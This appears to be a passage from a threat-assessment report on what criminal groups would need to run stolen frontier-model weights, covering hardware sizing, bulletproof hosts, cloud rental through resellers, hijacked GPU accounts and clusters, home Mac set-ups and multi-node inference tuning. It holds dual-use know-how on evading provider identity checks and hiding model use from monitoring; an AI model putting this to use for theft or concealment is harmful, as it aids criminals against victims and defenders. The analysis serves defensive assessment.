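| Parameters used per token | 32 billion | 104 billion | 104 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 0.5 to 0.6 TB (estimate) | 1.56 TB | About 1.56 TB if stored as K3 is |
| Smallest standard NVIDIA set-up | 8 H200s (estimate) | 8 B300s or 16 H200s | Probably the same as K3 |

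K2.6 would leave almost half the memory of an eight-GPU H200 node free. A group that obtained one such node could therefore run a trillion-parameter model, but would need a second node for K3.

K3.1 Pro also shows that a model can become much more capable without needing more GPUs. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A group that had built a system for K3 in July could probably have switched to K3.1 Pro in November on the same machines, after updating the software. The group's next upgrade may be harder, because Moonshot plans to make its next flagship larger, according to 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

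### How large a stolen closed model might be

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their flagship models, so outsiders have to infer them from prices and speeds. In December 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Press reports put the original GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. If Epoch was right, either of the two newer models would have fitted on a single node of eight H200s, even at 16 bits per parameter. Those estimates are two years old, and the developers have replaced both models several times since.

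Estimates of a model's size based on its speed have wide margins of error. An observed speed sets a limit on how many bytes a model reads per token, but a mixture-of-experts model may store many times more than it reads. Speculative decoding roughly tripled K3's speed in vLLM's tests, so an assessor judging by speed alone might think K3 reads about a third as many bytes per token as it does. An assessor is better off using a range of sizes than a single figure.

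The next table applies the add-a-fifth rule to K3 and to models two and four times its size, all with 4-bit weights. It assumes the number of GPUs must be 8, 16, 32 or 64, as engines often require.

| Size of stolen model | Memory needed | B300s | H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion parameters (same as K3) | 1.7 TB | 8 | 16 |
| 5.6 trillion | 3.4 TB | 16 | 32 |
| 11.2 trillion | 6.7 TB | 32 | 64 |

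By memory alone, 24 H200s would just hold the middle model and 48 the largest, with almost nothing to spare.

The memory a model needs depends as much on the number of bits per weight as on the number of parameters. A closed model with as many parameters as K3, stored at 16 bits per weight, would take 5.6 TB, or 6.7 TB with the extra fifth, the same as a 4-bit model with four times as many parameters. The thief could compress it to 4 bits, but Moonshot trained K3 to tolerate 4-bit weights, and a developer that serves its model at higher precision may not have done the same. The thief might then have to choose between a worse model and up to four times as many GPUs.

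The largest model in the table, with 11.2 trillion parameters, would fit in one rack of NVIDIA's most tightly connected equipment if its weights were stored at 4 or 8 bits each. NVIDIA lists 72 GPUs and 20 TB of memory for its GB300 rack. At 16 bits, the weights alone would take 22.4 TB, and the thief would need a second rack.

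## Where a criminal group could get enough GPUs

To run a model the size of Kimi K3, a gang needs a node of eight B300s or two connected nodes of H200s. It could look for them at a host that caters to criminals, rent them from an ordinary cloud company, or take over other people's machines. It could also run the model slowly on equipment that anyone can buy, instead of data-centre GPUs.

### What bulletproof hosts sell

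Bulletproof hosts of the mid-2000s kept physical servers in countries with weak computer-crime laws. Criminals now typically rent disposable virtual private servers instead, according to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026). A virtual private server is a share of a physical machine that behaves like a separate small computer. Criminals use them to control malware, publish stolen data, collect passwords and run forums, none of which needs more than a modest processor.

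Reselling is so common that the security company Trend Micro described a large number of hosts as simply marketplaces. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other online abuse, described hosts that get even their data-centre space and internet addresses through reseller schemes.

The best evidence on how hosts that tolerate abuse get their servers comes from MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analysed more than seven years of records from MaxiDed's seized servers. MaxiDed mainly listed servers for outside merchants, who copied offers from the websites of legitimate hosting companies, raised the price, and marked which kinds of abuse they would tolerate. The customer paid in advance, the merchant then bought the server, and MaxiDed kept a 20% fee. The servers came from 394 legitimate companies and cost customers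 40 to 54% more than similar servers sold for lawful use.

A shop like MaxiDed could in principle resell a GPU node, because its merchants could list whatever the legitimate companies offered and its customers could ask for more powerful hardware. But the business was tiny by the standards of AI computing. It took in $3.4 million in seven years and recorded 14,702 orders for servers, so the average order was worth about $230 at most. Noroozian and colleagues put its total profit at well under $280,000. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's page for K3, one user estimated that new hardware to run the model would cost $1 million to $1.5 million, and another thought that reasonable. At that price, MaxiDed could not have bought the hardware out of its profits.

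MaxiDed closed years before criminals had any use for a large language model, so its records don't show whether hosts stock GPUs today. They do show that the business model is a poor fit for a large AI model. MaxiDed gave no refund when the legitimate company behind a server shut it down early, so most customers rented for short periods and treated servers as disposable. That works for a phishing page, which its owner can copy to another cheap server in minutes. A gang that lost a GPU node would lose the prepaid rent on a very expensive machine, then have to find another and copy 1,560 GB of files to it. The copying alone would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

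A private model server also needs a bulletproof host less than a phishing page does. Hosting companies usually act because somebody complains about spam, scanning or a fake bank website. A server that only answers its owners' questions produces none of these, so it should attract few complaints. The gang would still want to hide its identity, but it doesn't need a specialist host for that if it can pay a reseller that doesn't check who its customers are.

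### What the Media Land case revealed

Media Land, a Russian company, is a better test than MaxiDed because it was operating throughout the recent AI boom. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned it on 19 November 2025. Its customers included the ransomware groups LockBit, Evil Corp and Black Basta, according to the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*. American prosecutors have since unsealed an indictment of its owner, Alexander Volosovik, two other Russians and two companies. The Justice Department's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* lists China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States among the countries where Media Land had infrastructure. No court has yet tested these allegations.

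The sanctions and the indictment give little detail about the machines, but two leaks give more. In February 2025 somebody published about 200,000 internal messages from Black Basta, and the following month a database from Media Land appeared online. HEAL Security's *Inside the Leaks that Exposed the Hidden Infrastructure Behind a Ransomware Operation*, which draws on work by the security company Analyst1, reports that Black Basta had about 200 servers through Media Land. A Media Land employee told the group that the servers were in a "private data center", not in rented space. One of the companies under sanctions is called Data Center Kirishi, which fits that claim.

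A host that controls its own building, racks and power supply could install GPU nodes without any legitimate company knowing who used them. But the details in the chats point to ordinary servers. Black Basta's machines used 17 to 20 gigabits per second of bandwidth in total, or roughly 100 megabits per second each, and the group planned to expand to 50 gigabits. That is a lot of capacity for moving stolen files, but bandwidth doesn't measure computing power. Risky Business, a security news service, reported that the Media Land database confirmed the presence of malware control servers, ransomware infrastructure and sites for leaking data.

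None of these accounts mentions a GPU server. The Media Land database contains server configurations, so an analyst with a copy could check it for GPUs, but its newest files date from February 2025 and a host could have bought GPUs since then. American export controls bar the sale of advanced data-centre GPUs to Russia, which would make the purchase harder and more expensive but not impossible.

Black Basta may not have relied on Media Land as much as the figure of 200 servers suggests. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta's Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* concludes that the group used bulletproof hosting only marginally. In September 2023, the group rented its most important servers from legitimate companies such as Germany's Hetzner, through a reseller that accepted cryptocurrency. The two accounts may describe different periods or different kinds of server, since Flare's infrastructure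 maps date from late 2023 and the chats continue for almost another year. Either way, one of the richest ransomware groups of its time seems to have run on ordinary rented machines.

A thief of model weights could still use a bulletproof host to store the files. At the 17 gigabits per second that Black Basta used, K3's files would take about 12 minutes to transfer.

Police action against these hosts has had mixed results. Volosovik's service failed for several days in April 2026, and a Russian court record from the end of that month shows he was under house arrest in an unrelated fraud case. Intel 471 had been tracking 2,240 of the service's customer domains. By June, 1,439 were still active, and about 80% of those still pointed to infrastructure it had linked to Volosovik. Some others had moved to mainstream companies, including Cloudflare and Amazon. The service survived partly because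 it kept rotating cheap front-end servers rented from 19 hosting companies, which a gang could not do with its only GPU node.

The group would also face risks less visible than arrests and shutdowns. Dutch police had been tapping MaxiDed's customer-management server for more than two years by the time it closed. A gang that put its model on such a host would have to assume that the host might already be under surveillance, or that the host's customer records might be published, as Media Land's were.

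### Renting from an ordinary cloud company

Black Basta's use of resellers suggests that a gang could get GPUs more simply by renting them from a lawful cloud company. Such companies rent out the machines that K3 needs, and Hyperstack published instructions for running the model on four nodes to attract customers who wanted to do so. If one of these companies accepted the gang as a customer, it would not need a criminal supplier.

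Whether a cloud company would accept a criminal group as a customer is hard to judge. Cheap servers are easy to rent under a false name, but a company loses more when someone rents an eight-GPU node with a stolen credit card, so it has a commercial reason to check those customers more closely, whatever the law requires. The checks can include proof of identity, a payment history, a business address or a conversation with a salesperson. Large clouds also limit how many GPUs each account can start, and the limits are usually low for new accounts. Sellers of stolen AI access already create accounts in bulk to collect free credits, but GPUs rented through many small accounts are hard to connect into one large machine.

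In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers. It also proposed that providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The department had not made the rule final by the middle of 2025. The proposed reporting requirement covered only training, so a gang running stolen weights could have fallen outside it. The identity checks would have been more relevant, but they would have applied only to American providers and their foreign resellers.

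Resellers are the weak point in any such system. The legitimate companies behind Black Basta's servers did not know who their real customers were, according to Flare. Similarly, Noroozian and colleagues found that most merchants at MaxiDed had no formal reseller agreement with the companies whose servers they sold. The researchers sampled servers at 22 reputable providers and checked the public records of who was using each internet address. In 76% of cases the records named only the provider, so an outsider could not have linked the server to a reseller, let alone to MaxiDed.

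If a gang got a node, the provider would know how many GPUs it was using and for how long, but would not normally read its prompts. The gang might therefore run a private model for some time without making the provider suspicious, as long as the bill was paid. An investigation that began elsewhere would be a greater danger, for example if police seized a laptop or traced a payment to the account.

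The gang would then lose everything at once, because the provider can switch off the machines and hand over what is on them. The Justice Department seized the cloud account that held the internal systems of subsidiaries of Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate whose services the department accuses of laundering money from online scams. The case involved ordinary business software, not GPUs, but it shows that alleged criminal enterprises can get cloud accounts and can lose them suddenly.

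Renting is the most plausible way for a gang to get enough hardware to run a frontier-scale model at full speed. Suitable machines are available to rent, and criminals already use the companies and resellers that supply cheaper ones. However, there is no public case of a criminal group renting an eight-GPU node to serve a large model, and moving from a cheap virtual server to a provider's most expensive product would be a big step.

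### GPUs on a victim's account

An intruder who gets into a company's cloud account can avoid the identity checks because the company has already passed them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in September 2026, described an attacker who got in through a GitHub access token that somebody had left exposed. GitHub is a website where programmers store code, and an access token works like a password for a program.

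Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) describes an attacker who switched on a company's AI services, installed tools for reaching models and started new machines. The attacker then asked for higher GPU quotas to keep the unauthorised work going. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that the intruder started high-performance GPU machines in April, at the victim's expense.

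At least one attacker has already used stolen access to start GPU machines, which is closer to what a group with stolen weights would need than anything in the bulletproof-hosting cases. But neither account says how many GPUs the attacker got, or whether the cloud company granted the request for more. The request suggests that the victim's existing quota was too small for what the attacker wanted. Most companies have no reason to hold a quota for eight of the newest GPUs, so a gang would need to persuade the cloud company to raise the victim's quota or find a victim that already did heavy AI work.

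The same Google report gives a more direct example of an intruder running a model. Google suspects that a group called UNC6508 put open-weight models on cloud systems it had broken into, which would have kept its questions away from monitoring by commercial AI services. Google links UNC6508 to China and describes it as an espionage group, so this is not an example of a criminal gang running a model. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* reports that the group spent more than a year stealing data from American and Canadian research institutions before anyone detected it.

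This case gives some support to Hultquist's claim that state-backed groups install their own models on hacked servers, but not to the claim that criminals do the same. UNC6508 chose victims that suited its purpose and had the patience to stay hidden in their networks. Press accounts of the report do not give the size of the models, so they may have been large, or small enough to run on one GPU.

The main problem for a group that hijacks GPUs is that the owner may notice the bill. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) advises organisations to trace any sudden GPU use or new cloud server to an approved project and a named person. A small company would probably notice eight top-end GPUs running day and night. Research institutions are easier to hide in because they already use so much computing power. A gang might get days or weeks of use from a hijacked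 node, which could be enough for one important job but not for a service that customers expect to work every day.

### Clusters built for AI

Some victims have more than one node, already connected and ready for AI work. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described ShadowRay, a campaign against computers running Ray. Ray is free software that spreads AI jobs over many machines, and its designers assumed owners would keep it on a private network. Some owners left it open to the internet, where strangers could submit jobs without a password. Oligo reported a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in November 2025.

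These clusters come closest to being ready to run a stolen model. An intruder who can submit a job to Ray can potentially use every machine in the cluster, and Ray is one of the tools engineers use to run vLLM across several nodes. The attackers mostly mined cryptocurrency instead, which earns money immediately and needs no customers.

Mining is also much easier to hide and to spread across machines than running K3. Each GPU can mine on its own, so the attackers lose little when an owner cleans up one machine. They can also keep a miner below full power so that the owner's jobs still run, which Oligo found the later campaign did. A gang could not run only part of K3 in the same way. The weights fill most of the memory on eight B300s, so the owner's jobs would probably fail to start and someone would investigate.

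### Why exposed home servers don't add up

At the other end of the scale, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported in January 2026 that they had found about 175,000 servers running Ollama open to the internet. If each had a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which is a generous assumption, their combined 4,200 terabytes could in theory hold almost 2,700 copies of K3.

In practice it is not enough for one useful copy. K3's weights would need at least 65 such machines, and intermediate results would have to pass through all of them for every token. If each machine held a few layers and took 50 milliseconds to send its results to the next over the internet, a single token would need more than three seconds, even if the calculations took no time. Dividing each layer among several machines would be slower still, because they would have to exchange results at least once in each of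 K3's 92 expert layers, and the delays would add up to nearly five seconds per token.

The machines would also keep going offline. If each one has a 99% chance of staying online for a day, the chance that all 65 do is about 52%. A gang could keep spare copies of the model's layers on other machines, but it would be doing difficult engineering on computers whose owners could switch them off at any moment.

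Short communication delays make a model much slower, even between computers on the same desk. In *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025), the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 generated 5 tokens per second when the machines communicated in the usual way. With the same computers and cables, it generated 25 tokens per second when a new feature of Apple's software cut the delay by 99%.

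The exposed servers can't act as one large model, but they are still useful to criminals for work that divides into independent pieces. A thousand machines, each running a small model, can write a thousand phishing emails at once because no machine has to wait for another.

### Frontier-scale models at home

Weinbach's cluster did not require a data centre, a cloud account or a victim's computers. Over the past year, enthusiasts have tested how large a model they can run this way, with better results than one might expect from the memory figures.

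Apple's Mac Studio is a small desktop computer whose CPU and GPU share up to 512 GB of memory. In a test by the engineer Jeff Geerling, four of them ran Kimi K2 Thinking, another version of the trillion-parameter K2, at about 28 tokens per second while drawing less than 500 watts, according to Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra*. An eight-GPU B300 node draws about 14,000 watts.

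K3 is nearly three times larger. MindStudio, a software company, describes four 512 GB Mac Studios running a compressed version that kept all 896 experts in each layer. The files took 817 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. The machines could in theory have held the original 1,560 GB, but compression also reduces the data they must read for each token. They generated 14.7 tokens per second and processed prompts at 238 tokens per second.

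A cheaper method puts most of the model in a computer's ordinary memory. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* describes a home test that used 768 GB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090s, NVIDIA's best gaming cards. A version of K3 with roughly two bits per weight read prompts at 50 to 70 tokens per second and produced about 4 tokens per second. The speed is bearable because most of the experts in slow memory are unused at any given moment.

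A computer can even run a model while leaving most of it on disk. The programmer Willison (2026) describes "streaming experts", where the computer fetches only the experts it needs for the next token. In March a user reported running the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 this way on a laptop with 96 GB of memory. But this method is slow. The experts K3 uses for each token take up about 26 GB in their original form, and a good home drive reads perhaps 7 GB per second, so the computer would spend almost four seconds fetching them.

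The company Pipe Network tried to make K3 smaller by pruning, which means deleting parts of the model. Its fastest version wrote about 0.2 tokens per second, and another, with 451 GB of files, wrote 0.14. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, notes that a 200-word answer would take nearly 17 minutes. Pipe Network calls these versions "non-interactive".

The table converts the speeds into words per day at three words to four tokens. It assumes the model does nothing but write.

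| Set-up | Model | Tokens per second | Words per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight data-centre GPUs of the B300's generation | Kimi K3 | 111 | 7.2 million |
| Four Mac Studios | Kimi K2 Thinking | 28 | 1.8 million |
| Four Mac Studios | Kimi K3, about 2.3 bits per parameter | 14.7 | 950,000 |
| 768 GB of ordinary memory and two gaming cards | Kimi K3, about 2 bits per weight | 4 | 260,000 |
| Pipe Network's fastest version | Kimi K3, pruned | 0.2 | 13,000 |

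NVIDIA sells a small desktop AI computer, the DGX Spark, with 128 GB of memory. In the discussion on Moonshot AI's page, a user argued that sixteen of them, which would cost about $100,000 including network equipment, would be the best way to run K3 outside a data centre. The user had seen clusters of that size work but had not yet run K3 on one. NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second for each machine, so sixteen could read the 137 GB that K3 needs for each token at most about 32 times a second. Delays between the machines would reduce that rate. The advantage of sixteen machines is that they have enough memory for the original 4-bit model, with no further loss of quality.

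The Mac cluster is cheaper if a buyer can find one. MindStudio prices the machines at about $16,000 each, or $64,000 for four, but adds that Apple no longer sells them at that price. The same user on Moonshot AI's page thought that even second-hand data-centre GPUs for K3 would cost at least $350,000.

### How much quality is lost

These speeds would matter less if the compressed model were much worse than the original. People who ran K3 at home mostly measured its speed, not the quality of its work. MindStudio's test is one of the few that offers evidence on quality. In it, the Mac cluster and a commercial cloud agent did the same coding task. Both produced good results, but the cluster took hours and the cloud agent took about 15 minutes. One task is too few to reveal a moderate decline in quality from compression.

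There are reasons to expect that compressing K3 further would reduce its quality. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, but nobody trained it to work with 2-bit weights. Pruning is riskier still, because it removes experts that the model may need for unusual requests. KOCPC mentions a loss of quality in Pipe Network's versions.

A small decline in accuracy could also have a large effect on long jobs. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time would finish about 61% of such tasks, but one that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish only 37%. The numbers are invented, and real agents can often notice and correct their mistakes, but the example shows why a compressed model might write a good email and still fail at a complicated intrusion.

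If a gang has to compress a stolen model so heavily that it performs like a free one, the gang has gained nothing from the theft. An open-weight model a third the size, running on the same machines without extra compression, might well serve the gang better.

### What slow private use would still allow

A ransomware crew with four Mac Studios and the compressed K3 could produce 950,000 words a day, far more than its members could read. A 200-word phishing email would take about 18 seconds, or just over a minute on the 4-token-per-second system. A slow model would be little more than an inconvenience for drafting, translation, debugging and questions about a victim's software.

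The Mac cluster could also handle long automated jobs. It would need about 29 hours to read nine million tokens and write one million, or nearly eight days to write ten million. A gang that planned its attacks weeks ahead could accept either wait.

The cluster would be less suited to sorting through stolen files. At 238 tokens per second, it could read about 20 million tokens a day, so a gigabyte of plain text would take around 12 days. A gang that had copied hundreds of gigabytes of company documents would have to search them with simpler software first and give the model only the most promising.

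Slow output would hinder live attacks most. In another case in Google's September report, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of instructions to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours, and the software did its own troubleshooting. The Mac cluster could write about 320,000 tokens in six hours if it did nothing else, but it would also spend part of that time reading the results of earlier steps. An agent that split those tokens among many simultaneous tasks would soon fall behind defenders using a faster model.

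In return, a home cluster gives the group privacy. No landlord keeps customer records, no provider can switch the machines off, and there is no victim to notice an unexpected bill. Four Mac Studios draw less power than a kettle, so the power company has no reason to notice them. Only an arrest or an informer would be likely to reveal the cluster.

In the home tests, the user with two gaming cards relied on a modified version of llama.cpp, a free inference engine, that already supported K3. A thief with a closed model would lack that advantage and would find it hard to ask for help on a public forum.

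## What it takes to run one model across many GPUs

A group must split a model the size of K3 across at least eight GPUs to run it at data-centre speed, and none of those GPUs can produce a token alone. Public software handles most of the splitting and coordination for K3. How hard this would be for criminals depends on how well that software works for an outsider and how much of it would still help with a stolen model.

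### Ways of dividing a model

A model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, combines it with large tables of weights and passes a new list upwards. If the whole stack fits on one GPU, the numbers never have to leave it. K3's 93 layers don't fit on one GPU, so operators divide them in one or more of three ways.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of each table and calculates part of the result, and the GPUs must add their parts together before any of them can continue. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) counts two of these exchanges per layer for every token, which makes about 186 per token for K3. At the 111 tokens per second that vLLM's developers measured on eight GPUs, that is more than 20,000 exchanges a second, which leaves less than 50 microseconds for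 each exchange and the calculation before it.

For a single user, each message contains 7,168 numbers (K3's internal width), or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so the delay in starting a message matters much more than how much data the link can carry. Mirzaei and Mitra tested a model with 32 billion parameters on eight older GPUs in one node, connected by fast direct links. Exchanges still took up to 30 to 40% of the time needed to generate text, and the GPUs never used more than about a quarter of the links' capacity during them.

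Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of complete layers, so that the GPUs form an assembly line. Each GPU only has to pass its result to the next one, which takes far fewer exchanges. But with a single conversation only one GPU works at a time, because the next token can't start until the last one has come off the end of the line. Mirzaei and Mitra give a formula for the idle time:

idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (tasks in progress + stages − 1)

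With eight stages, the GPUs are idle 88% of the time when they serve one conversation and 12% of the time when they serve 50. Long prompts also suit this staged layout, because the operator can split a prompt into pieces and keep every GPU busy with a different piece. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), an account by SGLang's developers, reports that this raised the peak rate at which each GPU read prompts to about 1.7 times that of a rival layout.

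Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and places different experts on different GPUs. With sixteen GPUs, each would hold 56 of the 896 experts in every expert layer. The routing component's choice of experts determines which GPUs receive a token's data, and the results must return before the next layer can start. If many tokens need experts on the same GPU, the other GPUs wait for it. Operators often combine this method with tensor parallelism.

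### The network between nodes

GPUs inside a node exchange results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between its chips. Traffic between nodes usually crosses a slower network, such as ordinary Ethernet or InfiniBand, which is faster than Ethernet and designed for large computing clusters. In their public guide, vLLM's developers rate the set-up of Moonshot AI's model as "hard" and list InfiniBand as a requirement for tensor parallelism across nodes.

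Adding nodes provides more memory but doesn't necessarily make a model run faster. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter model on a supercomputer with four GPUs per node. Under tensor parallelism, a batch of requests finished sooner on two nodes than on one, but beyond 16 GPUs the time stayed about the same or rose. In the test with long answers, communication between GPUs took about 1.6 times as long on 16 GPUs as on 8, which offset the gain from dividing up the calculation. The researchers had to use an older version of vLLM for one layout because the current version kept hanging on their system.

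A rough calculation shows how the delays add up. In a ring, one common way of combining results, each exchange takes 2 × (GPUs − 1) steps, or 62 steps for 32 GPUs. With 186 exchanges per token, each token takes about 11,500 steps. Assuming ten microseconds per step, the steps alone would limit K3 to fewer than nine tokens per second. Software can choose methods with fewer steps, but the estimate is of the right order of magnitude. Hyperstack joined its four nodes of H100s with ordinary Ethernet and got 5.8 tokens per second for one user. The slow network reduced K3's speed but did not stop it from running, and the model was answering eleven minutes after launch.

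NVIDIA's GB300 rack avoids most of this problem. Its nodes hold only four GPUs each, but NVLink connects all 72 GPUs in the rack. *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, by the model-hosting company Baseten, explains that these links are fast enough for tensor parallelism across nodes, which slow connections traditionally ruled out.

### One user's sixteen H200s

The most useful public account for judging what an outsider can do appeared in late July 2026 in the discussion on Moonshot AI's page for K3. A user wanted to run the original weights on two nodes with eight H200s each. The user's scripts show an existing cluster with job-scheduling software, so the user was not a beginner.

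The user first tried vLLM on 16 GPUs. Each should have held about 98 GB of weights, but vLLM put 130 GB on every one. With 32 GPUs, the load should have been 49 GB each, but it fell only to 127 GB. The user concluded that vLLM was copying a large part of the model onto every GPU instead of dividing it. vLLM estimated that the memory left on each H200 would limit conversations to about 22,000 tokens, which the user considered unusable.

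Attempts to work around the bug also failed. A layout that added pipeline parallelism loaded correctly on 32 GPUs, with 47 GB on each, but crashed before answering anything. A setting that the public guide recommended for these GPUs worked only on the next generation. A faster way of loading the files ran out of memory.

The user then switched to SGLang, which put 103 GB on each GPU. Its developers had published settings for H200s but marked them as unverified. The settings worked after the user fixed two problems on the cluster. The user had to specify which network connection each node should use, because the connection's name varied between nodes. The sixteen processes had also been overwriting one another's temporary files on a shared disk, so the user moved those files to each node's own disk.

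K3 took 13 minutes to start, including more than 11 minutes to load the weights. Once running, it began answering short prompts in about half a second. The user then measured its speed with up to 54 simultaneous requests, each for an answer of up to 512 tokens.

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, all requests together | Typical time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 28 seconds |
| 4 | 30.0 | 28 seconds |
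| 8 | 43.9 | 31 seconds |
| 16 | 76.9 | 43 seconds |
| 32 | 84.4 | 57 seconds |
| 54 | 146.9 | 60 seconds |

Any good administrator of computer clusters could have made the two fixes without knowing anything about AI. The user never repaired the memory bug, and succeeded only because a second free engine supported the same model. Somebody had evidently found a way past the bug by 7 August, since *Running Kimi K3 on H200* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 35 configurations tested with vLLM on H200s across several nodes. A later version of the guide to Moonshot AI's model also includes a layout with pipeline parallelism. Users of open-weight models get such repairs for free, often within days.

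### Why the GB300s were seven times faster

vLLM's developers measured 118 tokens per second for a single user on sixteen GB300s, and 370 with speculative decoding. The H200 user didn't use speculative decoding, so the fairer comparison is with 118, which is still seven times the H200 user's speed.

Faster memory explains little of the gap. Sixteen GB300s can read their memory about 1.7 times as fast as sixteen H200s. But the H200s reached only 3% of the 560 tokens per second that their memory would allow, so they must have spent nearly all their time on something other than reading weights.

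The user blamed the number format. K3's experts use a 4-bit format that the newest GPUs can multiply directly, while an H200 has to convert the numbers to 16 bits as it computes. This surely slows the H200 somewhat, but it probably doesn't account for most of the gap. SGLang's first working version on newer NVIDIA GPUs used the same kind of conversion and still reached 44 tokens per second. When the developers later replaced the conversion code, they gained fewer than six tokens per second.

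The network between nodes cannot explain everything either. In *Kimi K3 from day zero* (2026), umans.ai, a self-funded company that sells access to models, describes running K3 on two nodes of B200s in Amazon's cloud. Although the model was split across both nodes, it generated 79.5 tokens per second for one user without speculative decoding.

| Hardware | Connection between nodes | Tokens per second for one user |
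|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s in four nodes | Ordinary Ethernet | 5.8 |
| 16 H200s in two nodes | Amazon's cloud network | 16.8 |
| 16 B200s in two nodes | Amazon's cloud network | 79.5 |
| 8 GB300s in two nodes | NVLink | 111 |
| 16 GB300s in four nodes | NVLink | 118 |

Going from GB300s in one rack to B200s in separate nodes reduced the speed by about a third, and going from B200s to H200s reduced it almost fivefold. Different teams ran these tests with different prompts and software, so this breakdown of the slowdown is rough. The H200 user also gave no measurements of the traffic between nodes, and a badly configured network could account for part of the loss.

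The H200s probably performed poorly mainly because nobody had tuned the software for them. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* concludes that the H200's generation needs specially written code for K3, which did not exist, and that the hardware mattered less than "the absence of anyone working on it". The tests from 7 August list no result for any H200 configuration at 30 tokens per second per user or more. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — H200 vs MI355X* later put AMD's newer chip 40 to 133 times ahead in output per chip. That range is hard to trust because it uses the same H200 figure at three very different speeds per user.

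The work of SGLang's developers on newer GPUs shows what such tuning involves. At first, each token required hundreds of tiny GPU programs, each with its own starting delay. Over fifteen stages, with help from NVIDIA, the developers merged some programs, rewrote others and ran independent steps at the same time. This raised the speed for one user from 44 to 113 tokens per second. About 40% of the gain came from stages that sped up exchanges between GPUs, although LMSYS cautions that the largest of these stages also included other changes. Every GPU waits for an exchange to finish, so saving a microsecond there shortens the whole step by a microsecond, while saving one elsewhere often shortened it by only a tenth of that.

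Tuning can greatly increase throughput in a short time. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* describes a 7.7-fold rise over 25 days on the same chips with the same model, though the starting version had a serious fault. For sixteen H200s, 16.8 tokens per second is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a gang would get if it could use public software but not improve it, but it should not be taken as the most those chips could produce.

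### From one user to hundreds

Even without tuning, the H200 set-up would have been enough for a ransomware crew. It ran K3 at 16.8 tokens per second, or about 1.1 million words a day. That is only slightly faster than the heavily compressed version on four Mac Studios, but the H200s ran the original weights and could also work on many tasks at once. With 54 simultaneous requests, they would produce about 9.5 million words a day in total.

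One competent engineer with a public recipe and the hardware can therefore get an open-weight model of this size to answer prompts.

Paying customers would be harder to satisfy than a crew's own members. Split equally among 54 customers, 147 tokens per second is fewer than three each, which is slower than most people read. A group that gets a model running may still be unable to serve many users, as umans.ai found. The company had K3 running on two B200 nodes within a day of the release, without early access. The model passed all 44 tool-use tests, but the two nodes could safely handle only two long automated sessions at once. With four or eight, memory filled up and the work stopped.

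The company tried five layouts in under a week. The best used two B300 nodes, one to process prompts and the other to generate answers, and produced 1,163 tokens per second for 64 users while giving each at least 32. A single B300 node also beat the pair of B200 nodes, so choosing the wrong machines would have been expensive. The company concluded that any focused team can now serve such a model from the day of its release. But it was already processing a trillion tokens a week and had engineers who could fix faults in the engines, so its experience is poor evidence of what a gang starting from nothing could do.

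The best settings also depend on the number of users. Speculative decoding speeds up a single user's answers, but when umans.ai tried it with eight sessions at once, total output fell by 27%. The GPUs were already busy, and checking wrong guesses took time away from other users. A crew running the model only for itself would want speculative decoding, but a criminal service with many simultaneous users might do better without it.

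A service also has to give correct answers and stay online. Baseten found that most quality problems come from the front end, the ordinary software that prepares prompts and interprets the model's output. An intact model can still fail at long tasks if this software misreads its requests to use a tool. All the GPUs serving one copy of a model also depend on one another, so a single failure can stop the whole copy. A reliable service therefore needs at least one spare copy on separate machines.

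### When nobody has published the code

All of these operators had help that a thief might lack. Before releasing the weights, Moonshot explained K3's architecture to the engines' developers and contributed the first version of the model code. In a preview written days before the release, vLLM (2026) wrote that launch-day support is "rarely one pull request" (a single batch of new code). Part of the design had also been public for months. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot introduced K3's main attention method in a much smaller model in October 2025.

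An engineer with nothing but a closed model's weights would have to reconstruct three things: the calculations, the tokeniser and the prompt format.

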